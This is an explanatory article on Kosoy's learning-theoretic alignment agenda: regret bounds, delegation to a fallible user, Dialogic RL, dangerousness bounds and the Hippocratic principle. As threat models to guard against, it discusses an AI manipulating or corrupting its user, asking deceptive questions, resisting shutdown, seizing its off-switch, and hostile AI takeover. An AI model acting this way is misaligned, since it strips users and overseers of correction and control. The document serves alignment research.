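# Learning human values from a single imperfect user in learning-theoretic alignment

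## Why a fallible user breaks the usual learning guarantees

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Vanessa Kosoy, who works in the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Israel, first set it out in 2018. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy explained that the programme hopes to produce a model in which one can prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state conjectures as well supported as those of cryptography. Even with such a proof, the AI could be unsafe if the model's assumptions were false, just as a provably secure protocol can fail if a user chooses an easily guessed password.

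In Kosoy's proposals, an aligned AI gets its goals from one person, the user. Kosoy treats this as a simplifying assumption and leaves groups of people for later, following the general principle of starting with the simplest model and abandoning it only once it is well understood and clearly inadequate. Even a single user makes mistakes, changes their mind, cannot compute everything that bears on a decision, and can be manipulated. Each of these problems undermines the kind of theorem that learning theory normally provides.

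### Regret and traps

Those theorems are about regret. An agent follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. A *utility function* scores histories by how good they are for the agent. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and seeing what happens, the utility is usually a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Write $\mathrm{EU}_M^{\pi}(\gamma)$ for the expected utility of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $\mathrm{EU}_M^{\star}(\gamma)$ for the most that any policy could expect there. Regret is the difference:

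$$\mathrm{Reg}_M^{\pi}(\gamma)=\mathrm{EU}_M^{\star}(\gamma)-\mathrm{EU}_M^{\pi}(\gamma)$$

An agent that knew $M$ from the start would have no regret, so regret measures the utility an agent loses by not knowing $M$. A *regret bound* is a proved upper limit on this loss that holds for every environment in some class. If utility lies between 0 and 1, an agent learns the class when its regret goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. As $\gamma$ increases, the agent plans over longer stretches of time, so early mistakes matter less.

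A weaker alternative to a regret bound is to give the agent a *prior*, meaning weights on hypotheses about the world before it has any evidence, and let it choose the policy that does best on average under those weights. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that such an agent does well on average over a large ensemble of possible universes, while we live in only one. A regret bound covers each environment in the class separately. It also gives a speed of learning, which matters if an AI is supposed to work out someone's values within a practical amount of time.

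Some classes of only two environments have no useful regret bound. Suppose that in world 1, action A leads to reward 0 forever and action B to reward 1 forever, while in world 2 the rewards are swapped. The agent chooses only once. If it picks A with probability $p$, its regret is $p$ in world 1 and $1-p$ in world 2. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the agent loses, on average, at least half the reward it could have had. A longer time horizon doesn't reduce this fraction, because the agent can't reverse its choice.

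An irreversible mistake of this sort is a *trap*. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the example the "Heaven or Hell" problem and lists the ways learning theorists usually avoid it. They assume that the agent can recover from any error, reset it at intervals, or judge it only from wherever its past mistakes have left it. By the last standard, an agent that has entered Hell performs well, because no action available there would do better. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) concludes that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general classes of environments keep exploring at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is tolerable in a video game but not in surgery.

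Now suppose the agent can question a user before it chooses. The user knows which world they are in but, for illustration, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently each time. An agent that acts on one answer has a 10% chance of ending up in the trap. The majority of five answers is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and the majority of fifteen about 0.003% of the time, so an agent that can easily ask many questions can nearly eliminate the risk.

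Suppose instead that the 10% is the chance that the user has misunderstood the situation altogether and gives the same wrong answer every time. The answers will then agree whether the agent asks five times or fifteen, and the chance of the trap will still be 10%. The agent can't discover the misunderstanding by asking, because a user who is right in world 1 gives exactly the same answers as a user who consistently has things backwards in world 2. These two combinations can replace the two worlds in the original example, and the same calculation shows that the agent loses at least half of the attainable value in one of them.

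A regret bound for learning from a user therefore needs some assumption about the mistakes the user makes. It is hard to find an assumption weak enough to be true of people but strong enough to prove a bound.

### Delegation

Kosoy's first answer to traps was *delegation*. At each step the AI either acts itself or lets the user act, and the user's action has the same effect as if the AI had taken it. The AI observes what the user does and learns from it. Kosoy requires the user to be "$\epsilon$-sane", which means meeting two conditions in every state of the environment. The user must never enter a trap by taking an action that destroys value in the long run, and must have a probability greater than some possibly small $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

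The algorithm starts with $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the user behaves in it. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis according to the current weights, then tries to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any surviving hypothesis gives the user zero probability of taking that action in the current situation. If none does, the AI takes the action. This should be safe because the true hypothesis is very probably among the survivors, so the real user might take the action, and a sane user only takes safe actions.

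If some hypothesis does give the action zero probability, the AI delegates and learns from what the user does. The hypothesis it drew gives the user a more than $\epsilon$ chance of taking the action, while the other gives zero, so whatever the user does shifts weight between the two. The AI permanently discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold.

For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the resulting bound is

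$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma) < C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. Apart from a small probability of failure, the number of delegations grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps the agent plans over, a horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on regret to a tenth and raises the number of delegations about tenfold.

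Under this theorem, the AI ends up performing better than the user. If all actions are safe, even a user who acts at random is $\epsilon$-sane for small $\epsilon$. An AI that always delegated to that user would do just as badly forever, whereas Kosoy's algorithm approaches the optimum.

So the user may be nearly clueless about what is best, but must never pick the fatal action. Someone who picks it even one time in a million is not $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the independent errors in the illustration, which asking five questions almost corrected. Requiring the user to be sane in *every* state is also more demanding than it looks, because it includes states that only the AI would have brought about, such as the middle of an engineering project that the user doesn't understand.

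Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, relax some of this by doing without the list of hypotheses. Their agent can query a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation, and it aims to maximise the probability of never causing a catastrophe. The paper first shows that, in general, an agent that asks at a rate falling to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly have avoided it.

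To escape this they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes to worry about, and that advice carries over between similar situations:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The left side is the change in safety when the agent, in situation $x$, does what the mentor would have done in situation $x'$. The inequality keeps this change small when the two situations are close, so the agent needs to ask mainly about situations unlike any it has asked about before. Under these assumptions, the query rate and the total extra risk relative to the mentor both go to zero as the time horizon grows.

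The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, and allows infinitely many possible states. Kosoy's theorem needs finitely many states and hypotheses, and an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is intractable in rich environments. The 2025 paper improves on this, but its agent learns slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, regret over $T$ steps grows roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For $n=10$, cutting the average regret per step to a tenth takes about $10^{22}$ times as many steps. The agent must also measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to always noticing when a situation is unfamiliar.

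A change in the definition of regret matters more for value learning. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret against the mentor, whereas Kosoy measures it against the best possible policy. This lets them allow for a mentor who sometimes does harm, but it also means that an agent that faithfully reproduced the mentor's systematic mistakes would have no regret. Their mentor also follows one fixed policy, so their setup doesn't allow for random slips or changes of mind.

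### Kinds of error

"Fallible" covers several quite different defects, and a method that copes with one may be useless against another.

| Kind of error | Example | What happens if the AI asks again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random slip | The user presses the wrong key | Errors average out |
| Systematic error | The user always underrates slow-acting dangers | The same wrong answer comes back |
| Limited computation | The user picks a slow route because finding the fastest one would take all day | The same answer comes back, unless somebody supplies the missing computation |
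| Changing or incoherent beliefs | The user approves a plan on Monday and rejects it on Friday | Answers conflict, and the majority has no special authority |
| Corrupted report | The AI has talked the user into approving, or something has tampered with the input channel | Answers no longer reflect the user's own judgement |

Kosoy tends to explain irrationality by limited resources and noise. This position matters most for proposals that infer a user's goals from how the user decides. Even on this view, limited computation makes this inference difficult. A user who takes the slow route because they couldn't find the fast one looks the same from the outside as a user who prefers the slow route, and an AI that draws the wrong conclusion will pursue a preference the user doesn't have.

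Changing beliefs raise the question of which version of the user the AI should serve, and Kosoy later treats them as a game between the user's successive selves. Corruption is probably the most serious problem in the table, because the AI can cause it. If the AI's objective is the approval that the user reports, it can score well by manipulating the user. Corruption is also a trap in the technical sense if the user cannot recover from it, because the AI can no longer learn what the user originally wanted by asking. One can therefore try to handle corruption by delegation, assuming that a user left alone doesn't enter corrupt states. Later proposals try to explicitly bound the risk.

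### A person is too complex to model exactly

Kosoy's 2019 theorem also assumes that one of the $N$ hypotheses is exactly true of both the environment and the user. Learning theorists call this assumption *realizability*, and it is certainly false when the user is human.

The delegation algorithm can let the AI take a fatal action that the real user would never take. Some hypotheses correctly give this action zero probability, but they are rough models that predict the user's everyday habits badly, so their weights fall below the threshold and the algorithm drops them. The remaining hypotheses predict the habits well but give the fatal action a small positive probability. The action then passes the check, and the AI takes it without delegating.

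The agent can't keep adding hypotheses until one of them fits. It has to find a good policy for each hypothesis, at least approximately, so in practice its hypotheses must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The physical world, which contains the user's brain, is vastly more complex than that. Another problem arises when the user also thinks about the AI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates the general problem of agents modelling each other with an example in which Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, so the simulation never ends.

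Kosoy addresses this with *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision in which a hypothesis may leave parts of the world unspecified. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent picks the policy whose worst case over the set is best. A hypothesis about a user could specify only that they never knowingly drink poison. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but describing the people around it requires a set of distributions, because their behaviour may depend on their earlier dealings with the robot in ways that are hard to predict.

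Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret for hypotheses of this kind, measuring regret against the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. The bounds are not tight, but they determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than time raised to some power below one. The setting has no traps that last from one round to the next. As in Delegative Reinforcement Learning, the agent knows the reward function from the start, whereas an AI that has to learn a user's values does not.

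## Learning values by asking the user questions

Under delegation, the AI learns by watching the user act, so it learns only about choices that the user can make. Kosoy's next proposal, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, also lets the AI ask questions. Kosoy first described it in 2019 and presented it in August 2020 at the *AI Safety Discussion Days*, a series of online meetings for researchers, as a "draft proposal for an end-to-end solution" to the alignment problem. The descriptions are informal and include no theorem.

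The goal is a *subjective* regret bound. It compares the AI with an agent that knows everything the user believes, about the world and about their own values, and chooses the best policy according to those beliefs, rather than with an agent that knows the true environment. As the AI plans over longer stretches of time, its performance should approach that of the agent with the user's beliefs.

Kosoy argues that the AI can go beyond what the user can work out, because the user's beliefs can refer to computations that nobody has carried out. For example, the user who took the slow route may well believe that a certain search program would find the fastest one, and the AI can run that program.

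### What the AI asks

The AI asks the user questions in a formal language, each about the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. The language describes a model of the world that covers how the environment responds to actions, what the user values, and what could manipulate the user or damage the channel through which they answer. The model also includes the question interface, so the AI can ask how a line of questioning would affect the user. The AI treats answers as evidence of the user's beliefs, and those beliefs may be false.

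Nobody could read the formal version of an important question unaided, so the AI attaches an annotation in ordinary language to explain the question and convince the user that the translation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question if the annotation is right and they know the answer. Over time the AI and the user build a shared vocabulary. Once they agree on a formal counterpart of "injury", for example, the AI can use it to define "safe workplace". The user can also teach a concept through examples, but Kosoy wants the AI to generalise from them using a restricted class of rules, because a rich enough class would include rules that are agents with their own goals.

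Kosoy posed a simplified version as an open problem. The agent has a set of hypotheses about the user's beliefs, one of which, $h^*$, is correct. In each round it either takes an action, which earns a reward and ends the game, or asks an annotated question $q$. A "good" question returns $\mathbb{E}_{h^*}[\sigma(q)]$, the user's expectation of the quantity $\sigma(q)$ that the question is about. A "bad" question gets no answer, and an "ugly" one ends the game with zero reward. The problem is to find conditions under which the agent gets close to the best reward attainable according to the user's beliefs while asking few questions.

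Suppose the user expects a reward of 0.9 from one of two actions and 0.2 from the other, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the better one. If the agent acts immediately, it gets 0.55 on average. If it first asks a question that reveals which action is better, it gets 0.9, or 0 if the question turns out to be ugly. Asking is therefore better as long as the chance of an ugly question is below about 39%.

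### Keeping the questions safe

In practice, an ugly question is one that manipulates the user or exploits a flaw in the software. An AI that accepts every answer as valid has an incentive to look for such questions. Kosoy's main defence is *quantilization*, in which the AI chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of the questions that some default process would generate, instead of searching for the single best question.

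If the AI chooses from the top fraction $q$, any kind of question becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the default process. Suppose one in a million default questions is malicious and the AI chooses from the top thousandth. Each question then has at most a one in a thousand chance of being malicious. The method is useful as well as safe only if good questions are common enough to make up most of the top thousandth. Kosoy assumes this, on the grounds that finding a useful question takes much less optimisation than finding a malicious one. The risk could still reach almost 10% over a hundred questions, so the AI also has to use what it learns about corruption to steer further away from bad questions.

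An annotation can also be deceptive. To counter this, Kosoy suggests a form of debate in which the AI writes a second text to try to refute its own annotation. When the AI acts in the physical world, it starts from a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and departs from it only as it learns which departures are safe.

The user can also ask the AI questions. The AI translates each question into the formal language, argues for and against its own translation, and answers once the user accepts it. This creates another risk, because a detailed description of a possible future could manipulate the user. Kosoy proposes either keeping the answers short or designing the prior so that the AI recognises the danger and censors what it shows.

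A later variant adds a small prior probability that all the AI's assumptions are wrong and that shutting down is far better than anything else. The AI shuts down if it considers it likely enough that the user would confirm this if asked at some uncorrupted moment in the future. Kosoy presents this as extra protection for a system that should already be nearly safe, because it doesn't help if the user only notices the problem after a catastrophe.

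A reader remarked on how many parts the design has. Kosoy doubted that alignment could rest on extremely simple assumptions, and explained that most of the parts come from assumptions about the user. For example, the design includes quantilization and debate because people can be manipulated, and it includes annotations because the AI doesn't start out knowing how people communicate.

### The fickle user

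Kosoy wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence. If the user can't answer some questions, the AI can be held to a lower standard, by comparing it with an agent that knows only the obtainable answers. If the user contradicts themselves, the AI explains the contradiction and asks them to resolve it. In the first version of the proposal, the AI trusted later answers over earlier ones, and just before an irreversible step it explained the trade-offs between the possible answers and asked the user to commit to one.

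A user who changes their mind also undermines the definition of subjective regret. If a user updates by Bayes' rule, all their later beliefs follow from a single prior and the evidence, so "the best policy according to the user's beliefs" has a definite meaning. But if a user approves a plan on Monday and rejects it on Friday without having learned anything relevant, no single prior accounts for both answers. A policy may then have no regret by Monday's beliefs and a lot by Friday's.

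Kosoy's solution is to treat the user at different times as different players in a game. Economists have long used this approach to analyse people whose preferences change. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an essay on how a person's selves at different times cooperate or conflict, refers to Robert Strotz's 1955 work. Kosoy had earlier applied the idea only to values, giving the user a different reward function in every state of the environment. Dialogic Reinforcement Learning also lets the user's beliefs vary.

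Every possible history $h$ of the AI's actions and observations has its own player, who chooses the AI's next action after that history. Together the players' choices make up a policy $\pi$. The payoff of player $h$ is

$$V_h(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\mu_h}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\rho}^{\pi}\left[u_h^{\rho}\right]\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is a possible reality, $\mu_h$ is the user's beliefs about realities given the history $h$, and $u_h^{\rho}$ is player $h$'s utility function in reality $\rho$. Each player judges the whole policy by the beliefs and values the user has at that moment. The AI aims for an equilibrium, a policy in which no player could do better by changing only their own action.

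Regret then becomes a sum of *Bellman errors*. A Bellman error is the value lost by a single choice, assuming that all later choices follow the reference policy, which here is the equilibrium. Let $Q_h(a)$ be the utility player $h$ expects if the AI takes action $a$ now and follows the equilibrium afterwards. If the AI actually goes through histories $h_0, h_1, \dots$ and takes actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, its regret is

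$$\mathrm{Reg}=\sum_{n}\left(\max_a Q_{h_n}(a)-Q_{h_n}(a_n)\right)$$

Only players whose histories occur contribute to the sum, and in equilibrium every term is zero. For a user who updates by Bayes' rule, the sum equals the subjective regret defined earlier, so the new definition extends the old one.

Suppose a user has to choose between two options and is 60% sure which one is right. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and waiting a day subtracts 0.1. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6. If the user expects to judge with 90% accuracy tomorrow, waiting is worth $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the AI waits, and acting now would be a Bellman error of 0.2. If the user expects someone to mislead them overnight, leaving their judgement only 50% accurate, waiting is worth 0.4 and the AI acts now. Waiting is better whenever the user expects to be more than 70% accurate tomorrow.

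The AI therefore no longer needs a special procedure to get committed answers. The user's current beliefs about their later judgement determine how long the AI should wait. Sometimes the AI can avoid waiting by predicting what the user will come to believe, using the user's current beliefs updated on what the AI has observed.

An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. Suppose each day's user loses 1 point by exercising but gets 3 points back if the next day's user exercises too, and each cares only about their own points. If each expects the next day's user to exercise, they all exercise and end up 2 points ahead. If each expects the next day's user to stay at home, nobody exercises, and nobody would gain by being the only one who did. Both patterns are equilibria. If regret is measured against the second, an AI that never gets the user to exercise has zero regret. Kosoy notes that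 such coordination failures can't happen when all the players have the same reward function, but they can happen when a user's values change.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The user may be unsure of their own values, so they may change their mind because they have learned more about what they valued all along, or because their reward function itself has changed. Kosoy calls the first kind of change legitimate and the second illegitimate. The formalism can distinguish them because each reality $\rho$ specifies a separate utility function for every player, and the user has beliefs about all of them.

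In the example, suppose the AI could show the user a film that would make them want option B by tomorrow, whatever they value today. An AI that maximised tomorrow's satisfaction would show the film, because the user would then be fully satisfied with B and the AI would get $1-0.1=0.9$. But B has only a 40% chance of being right by today's values, so showing the film is worth $0.4-0.1=0.3$ by those values, compared with 0.6 for acting now. Today's player decides whether to show the film, so Kosoy's AI doesn't show it. If the AI could instead give the user accurate information that raised tomorrow's accuracy to 90%, it would, because that helps the user find out what they value today.

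The argument against manipulation is therefore indirect. Manipulating the user counts as regret, so an AI with a low enough regret bound rarely does it. Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubts arguments of this form in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. His example is an AI that seizes control of its own off-switch, which a regret bound would also rule out indirectly. He expects powerful AI systems to improve their models of the world through active planning, and thinks researchers would have to directly rule out behaviour like seizing the off-switch before they had any chance of proving the bound. If he is right, researchers can't start by proving a regret bound, though the equilibrium could still be the right target.

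### Mistaken and incoherent beliefs

The protection also depends on what the user believes about their own future. Suppose the user expects to be 90% accurate tomorrow but will be only 50% accurate. The AI waits, and the user ends up with 0.4 on average when they could have had 0.6. The AI still has no regret, because regret is calculated from the user's expectations. Similarly, if the user mistakes the manipulative film for an informative one, the AI has no reason to withhold it.

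Evidence can correct some of these mistakes. The beliefs $\mu_h$ reflect the whole history, so the AI should use the lower figure if it has seen the user's judgement get worse overnight many times and the user would accept this record as evidence. A user who would dismiss the record remains unprotected. Kosoy doesn't require the user's beliefs to be accurate, and a subjective regret bound could hardly correct a belief that no evidence would change.

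The user may also have no definite beliefs at a given moment. Kosoy models the user as a slowly changing table of questions and answers, but acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, because people's answers to many ordinary questions depend on the order they're asked in. Kosoy replies that incoherent beliefs have several equally plausible interpretations, and that the AI should do well enough by learning any of them. The model would have to become more general, but Kosoy doesn't expect the learning problem to become much harder.

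This is reasonable when little depends on the interpretation. But suppose a patient agrees to an operation if the AI first asks about their pain, and refuses if it first asks about the risks. The operation is irreversible, and because the AI chooses the order of the questions, it can also choose the interpretation. If both interpretations are equally faithful to the patient, neither choice goes against their values. But the AI would need a way to tell this case from one in which the order of the questions manipulated the patient, and Kosoy's reply doesn't include one.

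### The AI's options from the user's point of view

To choose between actions, the AI needs to know what the user thinks would happen if it took each one. This is complicated because the AI's policy can affect outcomes before the AI acts. Suppose the AI is selling the user's house to buyers who have studied its program. They offer less if they expect the AI to accept any offer.

Kosoy handles this by treating the policy as something the user chooses when programming the AI. The user's beliefs then assign to each policy $\pi$ a probability distribution $\sigma(\pi)$ over complete histories of actions and observations. To turn these beliefs into a hypothesis the AI can use, Kosoy uses infra-Bayesianism's worst-case planning. An imaginary adversary guesses the AI's policy, and the world behaves as the user believes it would under the guessed policy. If the AI ever deviates from the guess, it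 gets maximal reward forever. Since the adversary wants the AI to do badly, it has to guess correctly, so the AI judges each policy by what the user expects it to lead to. An AI that acts at random needs a more elaborate version. When a commenter called the endless reward distasteful, Kosoy was also unsure about it and was open to a solution without it.

### Attacks through forecasts of future answers

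Some alignment proposals have an AI forecast what the user would write after thinking about a problem for a long time, and then act on the forecast. Kosoy points out that in some possible futures a hostile AI has taken over and writes the answer itself. An accurate forecast may reproduce that answer, and an AI that follows it could help bring about the takeover. Forecasting a purely hypothetical future prevents the forecast from causing the takeover it predicts, but a hostile AI that arose for unrelated reasons could still write the answer in that future. Replacing one long forecast with many short ones reduces the danger, but a hostile AI might still appear within a short period.

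Dialogic Reinforcement Learning may also forecast the user's later beliefs, but it relies on them only as much as the present user would. Suppose the user in the example expects to be 90% accurate tomorrow if nothing goes wrong, but thinks there is a 30% chance that an attacker will control tomorrow's answer and make it wrong. The user's expected accuracy is then 63%, so waiting is worth 0.53 and the AI acts now. This defence works only if the user knows such an attack is possible.

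### When the user is too complex to model

All of this requires the AI to model the user's beliefs accurately, including their beliefs about how those beliefs will change. If the user's beliefs are too complex for any of the AI's hypotheses to match, realizability fails and the bound guarantees nothing. Incomplete infra-Bayesian hypotheses could capture some regularities in the user's beliefs, but Kosoy thinks they might not capture enough. An AI could then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but have too crude a model of the user to predict that the user would object. Kosoy therefore also requires a limit on the AI's *dangerousness*, which is the expected value lost by running the AI instead of following the baseline policy.

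## Guaranteeing that the AI does no worse than the user alone

Dangerousness compares two policies that differ only until some event $S$ that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. Until $S$ happens, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}\to S}$ follows the baseline and $\pi_{\mathrm{learn}\to S}$ follows the AI's learning algorithm. From then on, both follow the policy that is best according to the user's beliefs. The AI's dangerousness with respect to $S$ is the difference in expected utility, again according to the user's beliefs:

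$$D_S=\mathrm{EU}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}\to S})-\mathrm{EU}(\pi_{\mathrm{learn}\to S})$$

If $D_S$ is zero or negative, the user expects to lose nothing by running the AI until $S$.

The switch at $S$ protects opportunities that the baseline never uses. Suppose a user owns a forest they never visit, and the baseline policy is to do nothing. If both policies carried on forever, an AI that burned the forest down would still do as well as the baseline. But a better AI, installed next year, might find a medicine in the forest worth 50 to the user. If $S$ is the day of the installation, the forest is still there when $\pi_{\mathrm{base}\to S}$ switches to the best policy, but not when $\pi_{\mathrm{learn}\to S}$ does, so burning it adds 50 to the AI's dangerousness. Nobody knows in advance which event will matter, so Kosoy wants a bound for every $S$.

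A user who changes their mind has no single expected utility, and Kosoy again turns to Bellman errors. Let $V(h)$ be the expected utility of following $\pi_{\mathrm{base}\to S}$ from history $h$ onwards, and $Q(h,a)$ the expected utility if the AI first takes action $a$. Then

$$D_S=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n\text{ before }S}\bigl(V(h_n)-Q(h_n,a_n)\bigr)\right]$$

where the average is over the histories that the AI's algorithm produces. Each term is the cost of one action compared with the baseline, and it is negative if the action is an improvement. For a consistent user, the expected value after one action equals the expected value at the start of the next step. The intermediate values therefore cancel, leaving the original definition. For a fickle user, Kosoy calculates each term from the beliefs and values the user has at that moment.

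The bound has to hold even if the AI has no accurate model of the user. Kosoy requires it in every reality that meets a few basic assumptions, for example that the baseline and most questions are fairly safe and that people's beliefs don't change too fast. The AI doesn't have to approach the best policy in all these realities, which no learning algorithm could do.

### Shutting down the AI

In Kosoy's example, a user tries to shut the AI down. The AI can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without doing irreversible damage, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible to the user that makes them stop trying. Complying is the baseline, and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown. If the user expects a loss of 1 for each extra hour the AI runs and a loss of 1,000 if it resists offensively, an AI with a dangerousness of at most 5 can delay the shutdown for at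 most five hours, and its chance of resisting offensively is at most 0.5%.

Kosoy considers this much better than cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which the AI infers the user's reward function from their behaviour. CIRL guarantees nothing if the user doesn't fit any of the AI's models.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought the dangerousness bound was close or even identical to his attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Kosoy replied that Turner's method is one way of modifying a learning algorithm, whereas the bound is a condition that any algorithm either meets or fails.

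So engineers could use the bound with algorithms they don't understand. Kosoy imagines an AI that attaches a formal certificate of safety to each action, and a simple program that checks the certificates. People would only have to trust the checker. A certificate wouldn't cover damage done in other ways, such as by exploiting a bug in the operating system, and Kosoy treats that as a separate problem.

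### Whether the bound is achievable

An AI that always follows the baseline has zero dangerousness but doesn't help the user. To help, it needs reliable information about the user that doesn't depend on its prior. Kosoy suggests it can get this by testing its predictions of the user's answers.

The AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts the user's answer to each one and then asks the user. If it gets 1,000 in a row right, it can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 0.3% of such questions wrong, however complicated the user's beliefs are. It then takes only actions that this evidence shows to be safe. If it can't find a model that predicts the answers, it stays with the baseline.

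Kosoy also argued that the bound seems infeasible if Dialogic Reinforcement Learning needs debate. The AI would then have to know whether the user would keep to an answer after hearing the best rebuttal. It can become confident about the answer, but no test can establish that no rebuttal would change it. If 1,000 randomly chosen rebuttals fail, the AI learns that fewer than about 0.3% of such rebuttals would succeed, but a skilled debater would look for those few.

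### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a similar requirement, the Hippocratic principle: the AI shouldn't make things worse, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. Someone who has such an AI can run it or keep thinking about other designs, and the principle implies that running it is at least as good from their own point of view.

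The formal condition is

$$\forall T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\upsilon}^{\pi_\upsilon^u}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\upsilon}^{\pi^a}[V_\upsilon(T)]\right)_+\right]\le\delta$$

Here $\upsilon$ is a possible universe, $\zeta$ is the AI's prior over universes, and $\mu_\upsilon$ is the environment in $\upsilon$. The user's policy in $\upsilon$ is $\pi_\upsilon^u$, and the AI's policy is $\pi^a$. We measure the outcome at $T$, an event that is certain to happen eventually, and $V_\upsilon(T)$ is the value of the resulting situation from the user's point of view. $\delta$ is a small bound. The subscript plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, so only losses count.

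As a result, a gain in one universe can't make up for a loss in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and an AI gains the user 10 in the first and loses them 1 in the second. The user gains 4.5 on average, but the left side of the condition is 0.5, so the AI fails the condition if $\delta$ is 0.1. Gains and losses within a single universe do offset each other, so the AI may take a gamble if it is favourable in every universe the AI considers plausible.

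Like dangerousness, the principle compares the AI with a default at an arbitrary moment. The default is now the user working alone, and $V_\upsilon(T)$ replaces the switch to the best policy at $S$ as the way to count lost opportunities. The principle is weaker in one respect, because it averages losses over the AI's prior rather than limiting them in every reality that satisfies the basic assumptions. A loss of 10 in a universe with a prior weight of one in a thousand adds only 0.01 to the left side.

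Turner compared the principle to his concept of *non-obstruction*, which requires that switching an AI on not leave people less able to achieve any of a range of possible goals. Kosoy agreed that the two are similar. A Hippocratic AI must be non-obstructive for every combination of values and beliefs that the user might plausibly have, given what the AI knows. It must also stay non-obstructive for as long as it runs, because at any moment one can compare leaving it on with turning it off.

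### Hippocratic timeline-driven learning

An AI can satisfy the principle by always delegating to the user. To show that it can do better, Kosoy outlined a design called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HTDL). The user has a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against malign AI, and keeps reporting a *timeline*, which gives the chances of having succeeded or failed by various times if they carry on alone. In an example from *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, the user gives a 0.01% chance of success within the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failure, and a 99.98% chance of still working.

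Kosoy counts corruption of the user's reports as failing the task. A well-calibrated user's reported chance of failure therefore includes the risk of corruption, so it gives the AI an upper limit on that risk.

The AI and the user share one set of controls, as in delegation, and the AI works in rounds:

1. It watches the user work, and learns to predict what they would do and what they would report afterwards.
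2. It considers the plans the user might follow over a short interval, such as the next week, weighted by how likely the user is to follow each one.
3. It ranks these plans by the chance of success that it expects the user to report at the end of the week, and quantilizes by choosing at random from the best fraction $\varphi$.
4. It carries out the plan if it can show that choosing this way beats leaving the week to the user. Otherwise it delegates.
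5. The user gives a new report, and the next round begins.

Quantilization limits the risk of corruption in the same way as it limits the risk of malicious questions in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the user alone would follow plan $x$. Let $C$ be the set of plans that lead to corruption, with total probability $\varepsilon$. The AI chooses a plan in the best fraction with probability $q(x)=p(x)/\varphi$ and never chooses any other plan. Its chance of corruption is therefore

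$$\sum_{x\in C}q(x)\le\sum_{x\in C}\frac{p(x)}{\varphi}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varphi}$$

The chance may well be close to this limit. A corrupted user could report that success is certain, which would rank the corrupting plans highest.

Steve Byrnes's essay gives a version with five random samples. If a well-calibrated user is 99% confident of not failing within the next hour, their own policy has at most a 1% chance of leading to a trap in that hour. Byrnes's example of a trap is Russian roulette, which the user might conceivably play but probably won't. The AI draws five plans from the user's policy and takes the one with the best predicted report. The chance that at least one of the five leads to a trap is at most 5%. Otherwise, the AI probably does much better than the user would have. An AI that only maximised the predicted report might choose the trap every time.

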